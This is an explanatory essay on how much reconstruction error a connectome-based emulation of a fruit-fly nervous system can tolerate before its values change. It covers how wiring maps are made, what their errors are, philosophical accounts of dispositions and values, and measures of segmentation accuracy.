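# How much reconstruction error a copied neural system tolerates before its values change

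## How a nervous system is copied from its wiring

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a particular nervous system on a computer by reproducing its neurons, their connections and the signals that pass between them. The term is narrower than "simulation", because a simulation can match its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A language model trained on one person's diary, for example, is a simulation. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

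Work on emulation usually starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Some researchers are drawn to emulation partly because a copied brain might keep the original's values. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, recalls an early hope that AI models would act more in line with human values if thought and behaviour could pass into them directly from human brains, but is now less certain of this. That hope depends on keeping error low, because each step between a living brain and a running copy loses something or replaces it with a guess, and with enough error the copy will want different things from the original.

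### From tissue to wiring map

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents a map of the brain and nerve cord of a single adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. An insect's nerve cord does roughly the work of a spinal cord. The map is called BANC, for Brain And Nerve Cord.

The work begins with dead tissue, which technicians fix chemically to preserve its structure and then slice into sections tens of nanometres thick. For BANC, a semi-automated system collected 7,010 sections on tape. The brain's activity stops when the animal dies, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that pair wiring with recorded activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare. Whole parts of the nervous system can also be missing. BANC lacks the lamina, an outer layer of the visual system, and with it about 9,390 neurons.

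An electron microscope then images every section, and software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume. The BANC images are sharp enough to show a neuron's finest branches and its vesicles, which are around 40 nanometres across and hold the chemical transmitter it uses to signal to other cells. The images show little of the molecular detail that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires, such as receptor types and the distribution of ion channels.

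Software then divides the images into separate cells, a step called segmentation. Google's connectomics group uses flood-filling networks, which start at a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Segmentation software cuts some neurons into pieces (split errors) and joins pieces of different neurons together (merge errors).

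To find the synapses, Bates and colleagues trained two more neural networks, one for the sending side of each connection and one for the receiving side. About 13 percent of the detections were false (precision 0.87), and the software missed about 22 percent of the real sites (recall 0.78). The map also leaves out gap junctions, the electrical synapses that pass current directly from one cell to another.

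Proofreading, the correction of segmentation errors, takes most of the human labour. For BANC, 155 proofreaders did about 38.6 person-years of work. The map of a male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part. Proofreaders do not reach every fragment, and in BANC only 18 percent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. The sending cell is usually known, but the receiving cell usually is not.

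A synapse can excite or inhibit the next neuron, and the wiring alone does not show which. Another neural network predicts the transmitter from the appearance of each sending site, and modellers convert the prediction into a plus or minus sign. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) uses a typically crude rule. A neuron is treated as inhibitory if more than half of its sending sites are predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise, even if it has no prediction. Under this rule, misclassifying one neuron reverses the sign of every connection it makes.

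### From wiring map to running network

A map does nothing until someone attaches equations to it. Most whole-brain fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to a single voltage. Excitatory input pushes the voltage up and inhibitory input pushes it down. Between inputs it leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches a threshold the neuron fires a spike, drops back to rest and stays unresponsive for a moment. In symbols,

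$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

where $v$ is the voltage, $v_0$ its resting level, $\tau_m$ the time constant of the leak and $g$ the input from other neurons, which itself fades within milliseconds. Muñoz Arias lists the published values: rest at −52 millivolts, threshold at −45, a leak constant of 20 milliseconds, a fading constant of 5 milliseconds for the input, a delay of 1.8 milliseconds at each synapse and a pause of 2.2 milliseconds after each spike.

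The connectome enters the model through $g$. When a neuron fires, it changes the $g$ of each neuron it synapses onto by the number of synapses between them times a fixed weight, and the predicted transmitter determines the sign. Muñoz Arias set the weight at 0.275 millivolts per synapse for BANC. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once. Losing one synapse therefore changes very little in such a model, but losing a few hundred onto the same cell can silence a pathway.

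The parameters come from a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Its only fitted parameter is the weight per synapse, which Shiu's group adjusted until driving sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second brought a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis for feeding to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. All neurons in the model share the same electrical properties, and none fires until something stimulates it. The model omits gap junctions and neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond.

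The size of the network depends on which cells the modeller includes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) counts 172,433 neurons in the BANC map, including 6,404 cells labelled as non-neuronal. Muñoz Arias kept only cells that proofreaders had checked at least roughly and got 155,858 from the same map.

The last step connects the network to a simulated body, and the connectome constrains this step least. Both studies used NeuroMechFly, a physics model of a fruit fly. Minnick and colleagues connected it to the network with two fixed rules. One converts smells and approaching objects into firing rates for the sensory neurons, and the other converts the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps. Muñoz Arias converted the spikes of named motor neurons into torque at the joints, and recorded about 150 assumptions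 made in the process. Any hand-written rule at this stage can produce behaviour that looks as though it came from the wiring.

### Why the fly, and which flies

Most of the evidence on fly copies comes from four reconstructions, each of a different animal's brain. A reconstruction is a wiring map made from images of one brain through one sequence of software processing and human correction.

| Map | Animal | Coverage | Neurons | Published |
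|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | Adult female | About half the brain | About 25,000 | 2020 |
| FlyWire | Adult female | Whole brain | 139,255 | October 2024 |
| BANC | Adult female | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | June 2026 |
| Male central nervous system | Adult male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | September 2026 |

The hemibrain was a record when it appeared, but the edges of the imaged block cut through many of its cells. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimated that around 20,000 were left more or less whole. Their own map is named after FlyWire, the online platform where scientists and volunteers had been correcting the segmentation since 2019. An earlier release of that map, described in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, had 127,978 neurons, and the missing neurons were mainly photoreceptors.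 Shiu's model is about the same size. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, added a map of the male, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

The fly is the test case because its nervous system is small enough to map completely, yet it behaves in ways that might loosely be called wanting. It seeks food, courts, fights, and learns to avoid an odour that was paired with harm. Genetically identical flies also differ in stable habits, such as a bias towards turning left or right. A worm is simpler to copy but has a narrower range of behaviour. A mouse has a much wider range, but no one has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

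Biologists can also check a fly model against the living animal. Genetic tools let them switch a single type of neuron on or off in a behaving fly, so they can test a prediction that a certain cell drives feeding. Fly brains resemble each other closely enough for the comparison to make sense. Where FlyWire and the hemibrain overlap, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agree. Dorkenwald and colleagues note an exception in the mushroom body, the centre for learning about smells, whose principal neurons vary a good deal between individuals. This variation is a problem for studying what a particular fly has come to like or avoid.

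With several maps of one species, researchers can also ask whether a difference between two maps is a mistake in one of them or a real difference between the two flies.

### Where emulation stands in 2026

No existing model of any animal has everything Schons considers necessary for an emulation. These requirements include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes with activity.

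The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 300 neurons, and its first connectome dates from 1986. Models of it now crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple sensory cues, but the worm is still hard to model despite its small size. The best recordings capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Measurements of signals between more than 23,000 pairs of its neurons also show that signals often flow differently from what the anatomy predicts, partly because some travel outside the synapses. Even with an error-free wiring map, a modeller would still have to guess a good deal about the worm.

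Fly models cover the whole central nervous system but reproduce only some of its functions. Shiu's model reproduced feeding and grooming circuits, while most of the simulated brain stayed silent. When Muñoz Arias ran BANC and the male map in simulated bodies, the wiring produced reflexes, rhythms in single legs and commands for flight. The wiring alone did not produce coordinated six-legged walking or stable flight, which needed engineered controllers. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away.

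Researchers have modelled regions of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. One such model covers 230,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain in the 2025 report is one cubic millimetre.

Emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at 1/120 of natural speed on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and they cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure or less. The simulation therefore shows how large a network the hardware can run, but very little about any particular brain. Schons thinks the main shortage is of biological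 data, since consumer gaming hardware can already run a network the size of a fly's.

### The question

Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's faithfulness, meaning how well its predictions match a biological reference, as separate from whether it counts as an emulation. A copy can therefore be an emulation and still be inaccurate. The question of how inaccurate it can be before its values change leaves several things unspecified.

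How much error a copy tolerates depends on the kind of error, where it occurs and what the copy is supposed to preserve. A missed synapse, a wrong sign and an average used in place of a measurement do different damage. The 22 percent of synaptic sites that BANC's software misses would weaken every pathway somewhat if they were spread evenly across the brain, but could erase a pathway if they were concentrated on one small group of cells, even though the overall error rate would be the same. A copy can also reproduce a motor neuron's firing rate without behaving like the original, or behave like the original in one test and choose differently in another.

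Tolerance is the largest error of a given kind, in a given part of the nervous system, at which a given property of the original still holds in the copy. Here the property is a value, meaning a disposition to bring about, prefer or avoid certain outcomes, as distinct from the ability to do so. No experiment has measured tolerance for values directly, but experiments on flies have measured things close to it, including whether a simulated animal approaches an odour or turns away. The relevant result from each experiment is which outcomes the copy still seeks and which it still avoids, as the original would have, when an error of known kind and size is introduced into a known part of it.

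## What would count as a change of values

Behaviour is what a system does, such as walking to a drop of sugar on one occasion. An ability is what it could do if it were motivated to. A fly that has just eaten may ignore the sugar, but it can still walk there. A disposition is what a system would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A value is a disposition directed at outcomes. The fly still values sugar after the meal, since it would go to the sugar again once it was hungry.

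The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if it sits on a shelf for a century without breaking. The simplest definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Philosophers have found several counterexamples. A glass in packing material is fragile but would not break if struck. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hated the sound then tore it apart. A dead wire is not disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it, but it would do so if an attached device made it live at the instant of contact.

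A copied nervous system's dispositions can be hidden, mimicked or changed during testing. A faulty simulated leg can hide a disposition to approach food. A hand-written rule in the simulated body can make the copy approach food even if it lacks that disposition. A copy that learns may acquire a liking for an odour during the test meant to measure it.

Some philosophers, such as Choi and Gundersen, reject the counterexamples. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply when struck. This disagreement matters little for a copy as long as the experimenter states the circumstances. For example, "approaches food, given working legs" describes the network, which is the part that copying reproduces.

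### Four imperfect copies

Suppose a fly seeks sugar, and a copying error leaves its simulated legs motionless although the network still sends them the right commands. The copy has lost the behaviour and the ability, but not the value, because it would go to the sugar if its legs worked. It may still show the value in other ways, such as extending its proboscis when sugar touches it. People can also have an ability without the motivation to use it. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives the example of a spouse who can spend time smoothing over tensions in a marriage but has no tendency to do it.

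Motivation can also fail for all goals at once. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, quote Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave people seeing all the good they might do but lacking the will to do it. A copy whose neurons all fire too weakly might be in a comparable state, approaching nothing and avoiding nothing. Its stillness would not show that it had stopped preferring sugar to something bitter. Offering it both under stronger stimulation might reveal the preference.

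A copy that walks perfectly but avoids sugar would pass any test of gait, speed or smell, yet its value appears to have reversed. In fly models, the comparable change is in valence, the balance between output neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance. Before calling this a change of value, an experimenter would have to rule out a mistake in perception. If an error has connected the sugar sensors to the pathway for bitter tastes, the copy may still seek sweetness and avoid bitterness, but mistake sugar for something bitter. Stimulating the sweet pathway directly, bypassing the sensors, would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict where the copy will go.

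A copy might agree with the original on every test and still differ in a situation that no one tried. Its values already differ, because a disposition includes what the system would do in circumstances that never arise. Tests can easily miss such a difference. A laboratory that presents ten odours one at a time, to a hungry copy and to a fed one, runs 20 tests. The same ten odours, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 situations once hunger is included. Some differences matter more than others. For Schwitzgebel, having an attitude means matching its typical profile of dispositions "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and he excuses failures that occur when conditions are abnormal. So a difference that appears only at a temperature that would kill a living fly counts for little, but a different response to two common odours together counts for a lot,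 even if the laboratory never mixed them.

The hardest case is a copy that has exactly the original's preferences but learns new ones differently. Many fly models are extreme versions of this because they are built on a fixed wiring map and cannot learn at all. An essay in Asterisk on simulating worms gives this inability to learn as a reason to expect such a model to diverge from the real animal. Learning changes the strength of synapses and the properties of neurons, including how easily they fire.

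Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, distinguish the strength of a belief or desire from how stable that strength is under experience, new information and reflection. Their example is a mother who is equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few match results could change her mind about the team, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son. Likewise, an original and its copy might both choose an odour in 80 trials out of 100, but after one pairing of the odour with a shock, the original might choose it in 20 and the copy in 75. Their preferences were equally strong when the copy was made but differed in stability. Keeping old preferences and acquiring new ones are therefore separate properties, and a copy may have only one of them.

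### Which accounts of valuing fit a fly

Whether each of these copies has changed its values depends partly on what a value is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states the main theories in terms that could apply to any organism. On the most widely held theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This definition is too broad, because it implies that anyone with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter. The usual fix is to require that the organism be disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring about the outcome.

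A fly may not believe anything, but a weaker requirement can largely replace belief. If a fly turns left when sugar is on its left, turns right when sugar is on its right, and flies when there is a gap to cross, its disposition is aimed at reaching the sugar. If it turns left whenever it smells sugar, wherever the sugar is, it has only a fixed response. A copy can therefore keep a movement but lose the value that the movement served.

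Functional accounts define a desire by its function, so a desire for food is a state whose function is to get the organism fed, whether or not it succeeds. If a copying error makes a circuit that evolved to bring flies to food drive the copy away from sugar, the circuit's function has arguably not changed. The copy would then have a malfunctioning desire for food rather than a new aversion. That may be a fair description of an injured animal, but it is a poor one for anyone who needs to know what the copy will choose, because its disposition to avoid sugar is a better guide to that.

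According to a learning-based theory that the philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed from work by Fred Dretske, an organism desires an outcome if it uses representations of that outcome to drive reward-based learning. This makes the fourth copy's defect much more serious, because a copy that still walks to sugar but learns nothing from getting it would not desire sugar at all. Few people would accept this as a definition of the everyday word "desire", and according to the encyclopedia, the theory has less intuitive appeal than any of its rivals. But it applies readily to flies, which learn from reward and punishment.

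Other theories of desire fit the fly badly or not at all. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so flies have desires only if they can feel pleasure, and comparing behaviour would not settle whether they can. On another, to desire something is to believe it is good. This is hard to square even with rats, which seem to want to get away from cats without having any concept of goodness. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, the thought of the desired thing keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, and no one has shown that this happens in a fly.

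Some philosophers set a higher standard for valuing than for desiring. Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if the person wants it to lead to action and has no objection to wanting this. Gary Watson ties the higher-order attitude to the person's judgments of what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman requires an intention or policy of treating the desire as a reason. As far as anyone knows, a fly has no attitudes towards its own desires, so on any of these accounts it has no values for a copying error to change.

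Sayre-McCord and Smith think that reflective endorsement is an incomplete standard even for people. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire for drink to have no effect, yet that desire may still be central to who she is. They instead identify a person with the beliefs and desires stable enough to be characteristic of her, whether or not she approves of them. This standard can apply to an animal that never reflects. Robinson-Green reaches a similar position by arguing that much of what people find when they look inward is confabulation, and that dispositions to behave give a more authentic picture of the self. Animals that cannot introspect also have such dispositions.

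Schwitzgebel's account is the most convenient for copies because it sets no condition on the internal mechanism. He imagines aliens who trade gold for molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum and feel pleased when they succeed. People would naturally say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold, without knowing anything about their biology. By the same reasoning, a simulation with the right profile would share the original's values even if it worked quite differently and was not an emulation. However, the profile includes feelings and thoughts as well as actions, and in a fly only the actions can be tested.

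*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) uses "value" in a different sense, to mean something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This is a theory of what is valuable, so a copy could come to hate something valuable in Lewis's sense without making it any less valuable. Copying could change what the system in fact favours.

Experiments on flies can therefore provide evidence about values in the sense of outcome-directed dispositions, and about the learning that shapes them, but not about endorsement. A copy of the alcoholic might keep her desire for drink but lose her wish to be rid of that desire, and no experiment on flies could estimate how much reconstruction error would cause this.

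### Tolerance as a function

Besides the kind of error and the property under test, tolerance depends on how much failure is acceptable, so it is a function and not a single number. Let $e$ be the amount of error, for example the percentage of synapses missing from the map. Then

$$T(k, p, \varepsilon, \delta) = \max\{\, e : \text{for all } e' \le e,\; \mathbb{E}[L_p(k,e')] \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ \Pr[F_p(k,e')] \le \delta \,\}$$

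Here $k$ is the kind of error, including where in the nervous system it falls, and $p$ is the property. The loss $L_p$ measures how far the copy departs from the original on that property, and $F_p$ is the event of outright failure. The average loss may be at most $\varepsilon$ and the probability of failure at most $\delta$. Both are calculated across many copies made by the same method with the same amount of error. The condition must also hold at every smaller amount of error, because damage need not grow steadily as error increases. For example, two errors may cancel, so that a copy fails with 10 percent of its synapses missing but passes with 15 percent missing.

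We need two limits because an average can hide rare, severe failures. In the invented example below, the original approaches a food odour in 90 of 100 trials. The loss is the difference between the original's approach rate and the copy's, in percentage points. A few copies reverse this preference and approach in only 10 trials, a loss of 80 points, while the others stay close to the original.

| Synapses removed | Copies that reverse, per 1,000 | Loss in each of the others | Average loss |
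|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1 point | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 2 | 1 point | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 20 | 2 points | 3.6 points |
| 30% | 100 | 4 points | 11.6 points |

For the same animals and the same damage, the largest acceptable error in the table depends on the standard. It is 20 percent if the average loss must be no more than 5 points, but 5 percent if no more than one copy in 1,000 may reverse. At 10 percent error, the average loss is barely higher than at 5 percent, but two copies in every 1,000 flee from food.

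Small experiments will usually miss failures this rare. If 2 in 1,000 copies reverse, a test of 50 copies would find no reversals about nine times in ten. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an experimenter would need to test about 3,000 copies and see none reverse. The average also gives little reassurance to someone who makes a single copy, because that copy may be one that reverses.

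The same arithmetic applies across situations within one copy. A copy that matches the original in 99 situations and does the opposite in the hundredth can have a low average loss. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens in the hundredth situation.

### The original on another day

All of this assumes a fixed original, but a living animal changes as it gets hungry, ages and learns. If it is tested twice in what look like the same conditions, it will not do exactly the same thing. The essay in Asterisk sets a demanding standard, that a good simulation should reliably predict what the real nervous system does from the same starting conditions and should not drift further from it over time. If a copy had to match one day's choices exactly, the original itself would fail that test the next day.

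The original's own variation is therefore a natural yardstick. If $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the relevant quantity is

$$r = \frac{d(\text{copy},\ \text{original})}{d(\text{original},\ \text{original on another day})}$$

A value of $r$ below 1 means the copy differs from the original by less than the original differs from itself. Suppose the fly approaches an odour in 90 percent of trials on Monday and 84 percent on Tuesday. A copy at 86 percent is within the ordinary range and a copy at 40 percent is far outside it.

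With only 20 trials a day, chance alone would typically make two scores from an unchanged fly differ by about 9 points, more than the whole change in this example. The repeated tests that measure the ordinary range have to come before the scan, because preparing the brain for the microscope kills the fly.

The philosophical case for such a measure comes largely from Derek Parfit's work on survival. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when direct relations hold between them, such as those between a memory and the experience remembered, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of one lasting trait. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping connections links them, even if they have few or no direct connections. Connectedness comes in degrees and weakens over time. An old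 man may remember nothing of a day in his childhood and still be continuous with the boy who lived it.

Parfit suggests that connectedness is the more important element in survival. He imagines beings who reproduce by dividing, and compares how close one of them is to its immediate offspring with how close he is to himself tomorrow. A later version of the theory defines two stages as strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Parfit's connections include memories and intentions, but a copy could lose some of these and still want the same things, so the relevant connections for values are the lasting traits.

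Whether the copy is the original is a separate question from whether its values have changed. Parfit (1984) distinguishes being one and the same thing from being exactly alike, as two white billiard balls can be. Having the same values is a kind of likeness. Parfit's imagined teletransporter records the state of every cell in a traveller and builds a replica on Mars. It makes no copying errors, so the replica begins with all the traveller's intentions and attachments.

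A replica can come to differ from the original after copying, even if the copying itself changed nothing. *Persons in Prospect* quotes Parfit's rough figures for this change. He considers a replica that matches him as he was ten days ago about as good as ordinary survival, but one that has lived its own life for forty years not nearly as good. Whether a copy counts as changed therefore depends largely on the interval chosen for comparison. Allowing only as much difference as people show after a night's sleep is a strict test, while allowing as much as they show after forty years would exclude almost no copies.

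When copies are made from other copies, each can also be connected to the one before it without the last being connected to the original. If each copy approaches the odour 5 percentage points less often than the one before it, every step is within the 6 points by which the original varied overnight, but after ten steps the rate has fallen from 90 percent to 40. Each new copy has to be compared with the original, because comparing it only with the copy before it would never reveal a problem.

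One objection to measuring copying error against ordinary change is that ordinary change happens for reasons. A fly that stops approaching an odour after a shock has learned something about the odour, and a person who gives up a political belief may have heard a good argument. A synapse lost in copying is not a response to anything in the world, so a copying error would not be acceptable merely because it is no larger than an ordinary change. People also welcome some changes in themselves. Parfit remarks that only the very self-satisfied would regard a change in some of their traits and desires as death, but those who seek such a change usually want it to go in a particular direction.

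The objection is right that some ordinary changes of values happen for good reasons, but many others don't. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that a belief may be unstable because its holder is following shifting evidence, forgets what she concluded, or adopts the views of whoever is around. In a related dispute about dementia, some bioethicists discount a patient's new values because the disease caused them, while others reply that anyone still capable of valuing has values that deserve respect. Both sides accept that the values have changed. The cause of a change affects whether to accept it, but not how large it is.

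A fly's preferences vary both for no apparent reason and in response to events, and the two kinds of variation can be measured separately. Repeated tests at the same level of hunger, with no training in between, measure the unexplained variation, which is the fair comparison for copying error. This variation usually passes but a wiring error persists, so comparing averages over many days is a stricter test. Tests before and after a meal or a shock show how the fly responds to events, and the copy ought to respond in the same way. If a shock would have stopped the original from approaching an odour but the copy still approaches it, the copy has departed from the original even though its preference has not changed.

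## Errors in the wiring map and how they are corrected

Most errors that a copy inherits from its wiring map arise during segmentation and synapse detection. Segmentation usually has two stages. The first cuts the image volume into fragments small enough that each almost certainly lies inside one cell, so every neuron starts out in many pieces. The second joins pieces that appear to belong together. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90 million segments in the segmentation of the male fly, which has fewer than 170,000 neurons.

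### Why thin branches break

A segmentation network processes a small window of the image at a time, so it has little information about the shape of the whole cell. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a limit of the best current methods. The limit matters little for a thick branch, which has plenty of interior and clear membranes on both sides. But a branch 100 nanometres across is only about six pixels wide in BANC's segmentation, and if it runs parallel to the sections, it appears in two or three of them.

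A single bad section can break a branch. Ten of BANC's 7,010 sections yielded no images, and another 30 yielded only some. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, a study of the fly's visual pathways, reports that missing sections in the images behind FlyWire left branches unfinished and shifted sections joined branches to the wrong cells. Some neurons also had unusually dark interiors, perhaps from damage during dissection, and the software reconstructed them poorly.

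The parts of a wiring map most prone to error differ between species. In the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the dendrites, which receive signals, are thick, and the axons, which send them, are thin. According to the map's user guide, MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, most inputs on an uncorrected dendrite are accurate, but the connections of an uncorrected axon are not fit for analysis.

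In flies, by contrast, receiving sites are harder to match to a neuron than sending sites. Many of a fly neuron's inputs land on twigs, short fine branches that lack the internal scaffolding of larger ones. In the preprint of the male map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), 94 percent of the sending sites belong to an identified neuron, but only 42 percent of the receiving sites do.

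The fly's anatomy partly compensates for reconstruction errors. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila*, found that most errors were on twigs, but that most pairs of connected neurons met on more than one twig. Losing a twig therefore usually weakens a connection without removing it. Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the mushroom body, are more vulnerable to these errors because their dendrites are among the finest branches in the fly brain. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* used these dendrites as a sensitive test of whether people who traced the same cells separately would agree.

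### What each error does to the network

A split removes true connections. The detached fragment stays in the data but belongs to no identified cell, so modellers leave it out, along with every synapse on it. A split near the tip of a branch may remove two or three synapses, but one at the base of the axon removes nearly all of the neuron's output synapses, and the simulated neuron can then fire without affecting other cells.

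A merge adds false connections. If the software joins neuron A to neuron B, the model contains one cell with the inputs and outputs of both, and a signal that reaches A also leaves through B's outputs. This is one way sugar sensors could drive the pathway for bitter tastes. The merged cell also gets a single sign, meaning that it either excites or inhibits all its targets. Under the majority rule that Muñoz Arias used, the neuron with more sending sites determines the sign, so the other neuron's outputs may all have the wrong effect.

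Merges generally take people longer to correct than splits. Huang and colleagues note that developers often tune their segmentation to avoid merges, even if that means more splits. As a result, the maps tend to have more missing connections than false ones, at least before correction.

Synapse detection also adds errors. A missed synapse weakens a connection in the map, or removes it if that was its only synapse. A false synapse strengthens a connection or creates one. If the software finds a real synapse but assigns it to the wrong cell, one connection loses a synapse and another gains it, so the total count doesn't reveal the error. The software can also reverse a synapse's direction, so that the receiving cell appears to drive the sending cell.

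Wrong assignments are easiest to spot when a neuron appears to synapse onto itself, because real self-connections are rare. In BANC, these apparent self-connections make up 2.1 percent of detected synapses. Bates and colleagues think that in most of these cases the software found the receiving site correctly but picked the wrong sender, and they recommend deleting them all. Deletion stops a simulated neuron from exciting itself, but it doesn't restore the true sender's connection. The 2.1 percent also leaves out synapses wrongly assigned to a third neuron, which look like any other connection.

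### Measures of accuracy

Variation of information compares the software's division of the volume, $S$, with a correct division made by experts, $G$:

$$VI(S,G) = H(G \mid S) + H(S \mid G)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about which true cell a point belongs to once its segment is known, and merges raise it. The second is the uncertainty about which segment the point belongs to once its true cell is known, and splits raise it. A perfect segmentation scores zero.

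Variation of information can be a poor guide to the wiring when it is applied to points in the image. Reilly, Garretson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Reconstruction Integrity*, point out that software can mislabel many points along the edge of a thick branch without changing a single connection. But mislabelling a few points across the neck of a spine, a tiny bump on a dendrite, cuts off the synapse at its tip. Variation of information also has no natural definition for a single neuron, which is a drawback for anyone concerned about one small group of cells.

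Expected run length is the average length of the error-free piece of neuron that contains a randomly chosen starting point. If the neurons have total length $L$ and the software recovers them in correct pieces of length $l_i$, then

$$ERL = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i l_i^2$$

and any piece caught up in a merge counts as zero. An axon 1,000 micrometres long scores 500 micrometres if a split cuts it in half and 905 if the split falls 50 micrometres from the tip. But if a third of the axon's synapses are on that last stretch, the second split has removed a third of its output for a small drop in the score. Reilly and colleagues object to a simpler measure, total length divided by the number of tracing errors, because it too ignores connections.

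Synapse precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that the software detects. For BANC, experts marked every synapse in 16 small blocks of tissue without seeing the software's output. The blocks came from across the brain and nerve cord but totalled less than 45 cubic micrometres. The detector may do much worse on some cell types than the average over these blocks suggests. Precision and recall also count a synapse as found even when it lies on a fragment that no one has attached to a neuron.

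Reilly and colleagues designed Neural Reconstruction Integrity to follow the wiring more closely. It starts from one true neuron and considers every pair of synaptic ends on it. A pair is a true positive ($TP$) if both ends are still on the same neuron in the reconstruction, and a false negative ($FN$) if a split or a missed synapse has broken it. False positives ($FP$) are pairs that a merge or a false synapse has created. The score is

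$$NRI = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In one example, the true neuron has three synaptic ends. A split detaches one of them, which breaks two of the three pairs of ends. A merge adds one end from another neuron, which forms two false pairs with the ends that remain. The score is 2/6, or 0.33.

| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| One neuron split into two equal halves | 0.67 |
| Two whole neurons merged | 0.67 |
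| A fifth of the synapses on every neuron deleted | 0.78 |
| One neuron in ten cut into nine pieces, each merged with one of the other nine | 0.86 |

The first two errors have the same score, although one removes connections and the other adds false ones. The last has the best score of the four, but it would be the worst for a copy if the shattered neuron were one of the few that drive approach to food. None of these measures reflects which synapses the animal's behaviour depends on, or whether they excite or inhibit.

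### The quality and cost of current maps

The two maps of a whole fly nervous system detect synapses about equally well. Berg and colleagues report a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81 for the male, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for BANC. The maps differ much more in the share of detected synapses that have an identified neuron on both sides, which is 18 percent in BANC and 40.1 percent in the male. That share is 41.9 percent for the FlyWire brain, 35.3 percent for the hemibrain and 44.4 percent for an earlier map of a male nerve cord.

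The two kinds of loss compound. If the software finds 78 percent of BANC's real synapses and both cells are known for 18 percent of those, about 14 percent of the real synapses reach the network. The same estimate for the male is about 32 percent. Both figures are rough because they assume that real and false detections are equally likely to have identified cells. A modeller can compensate for an even loss by raising the weight of each remaining synapse, but an uneven loss needs a different correction for each cell type.

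BANC's losses are uneven. Its Kenyon cells, which store what a fly has learned about smells, have an average of 36.6 outgoing synaptic links each, while those in the FlyWire brain have around 200. So although BANC's overall recall is 0.78, it may have missed four-fifths of these cells' output. Bates and colleagues explain that their method starts from the receiving side of a synapse and may miss connections where that side is indistinct. They suspect the same problem affects connections between the axons of sensory neurons.

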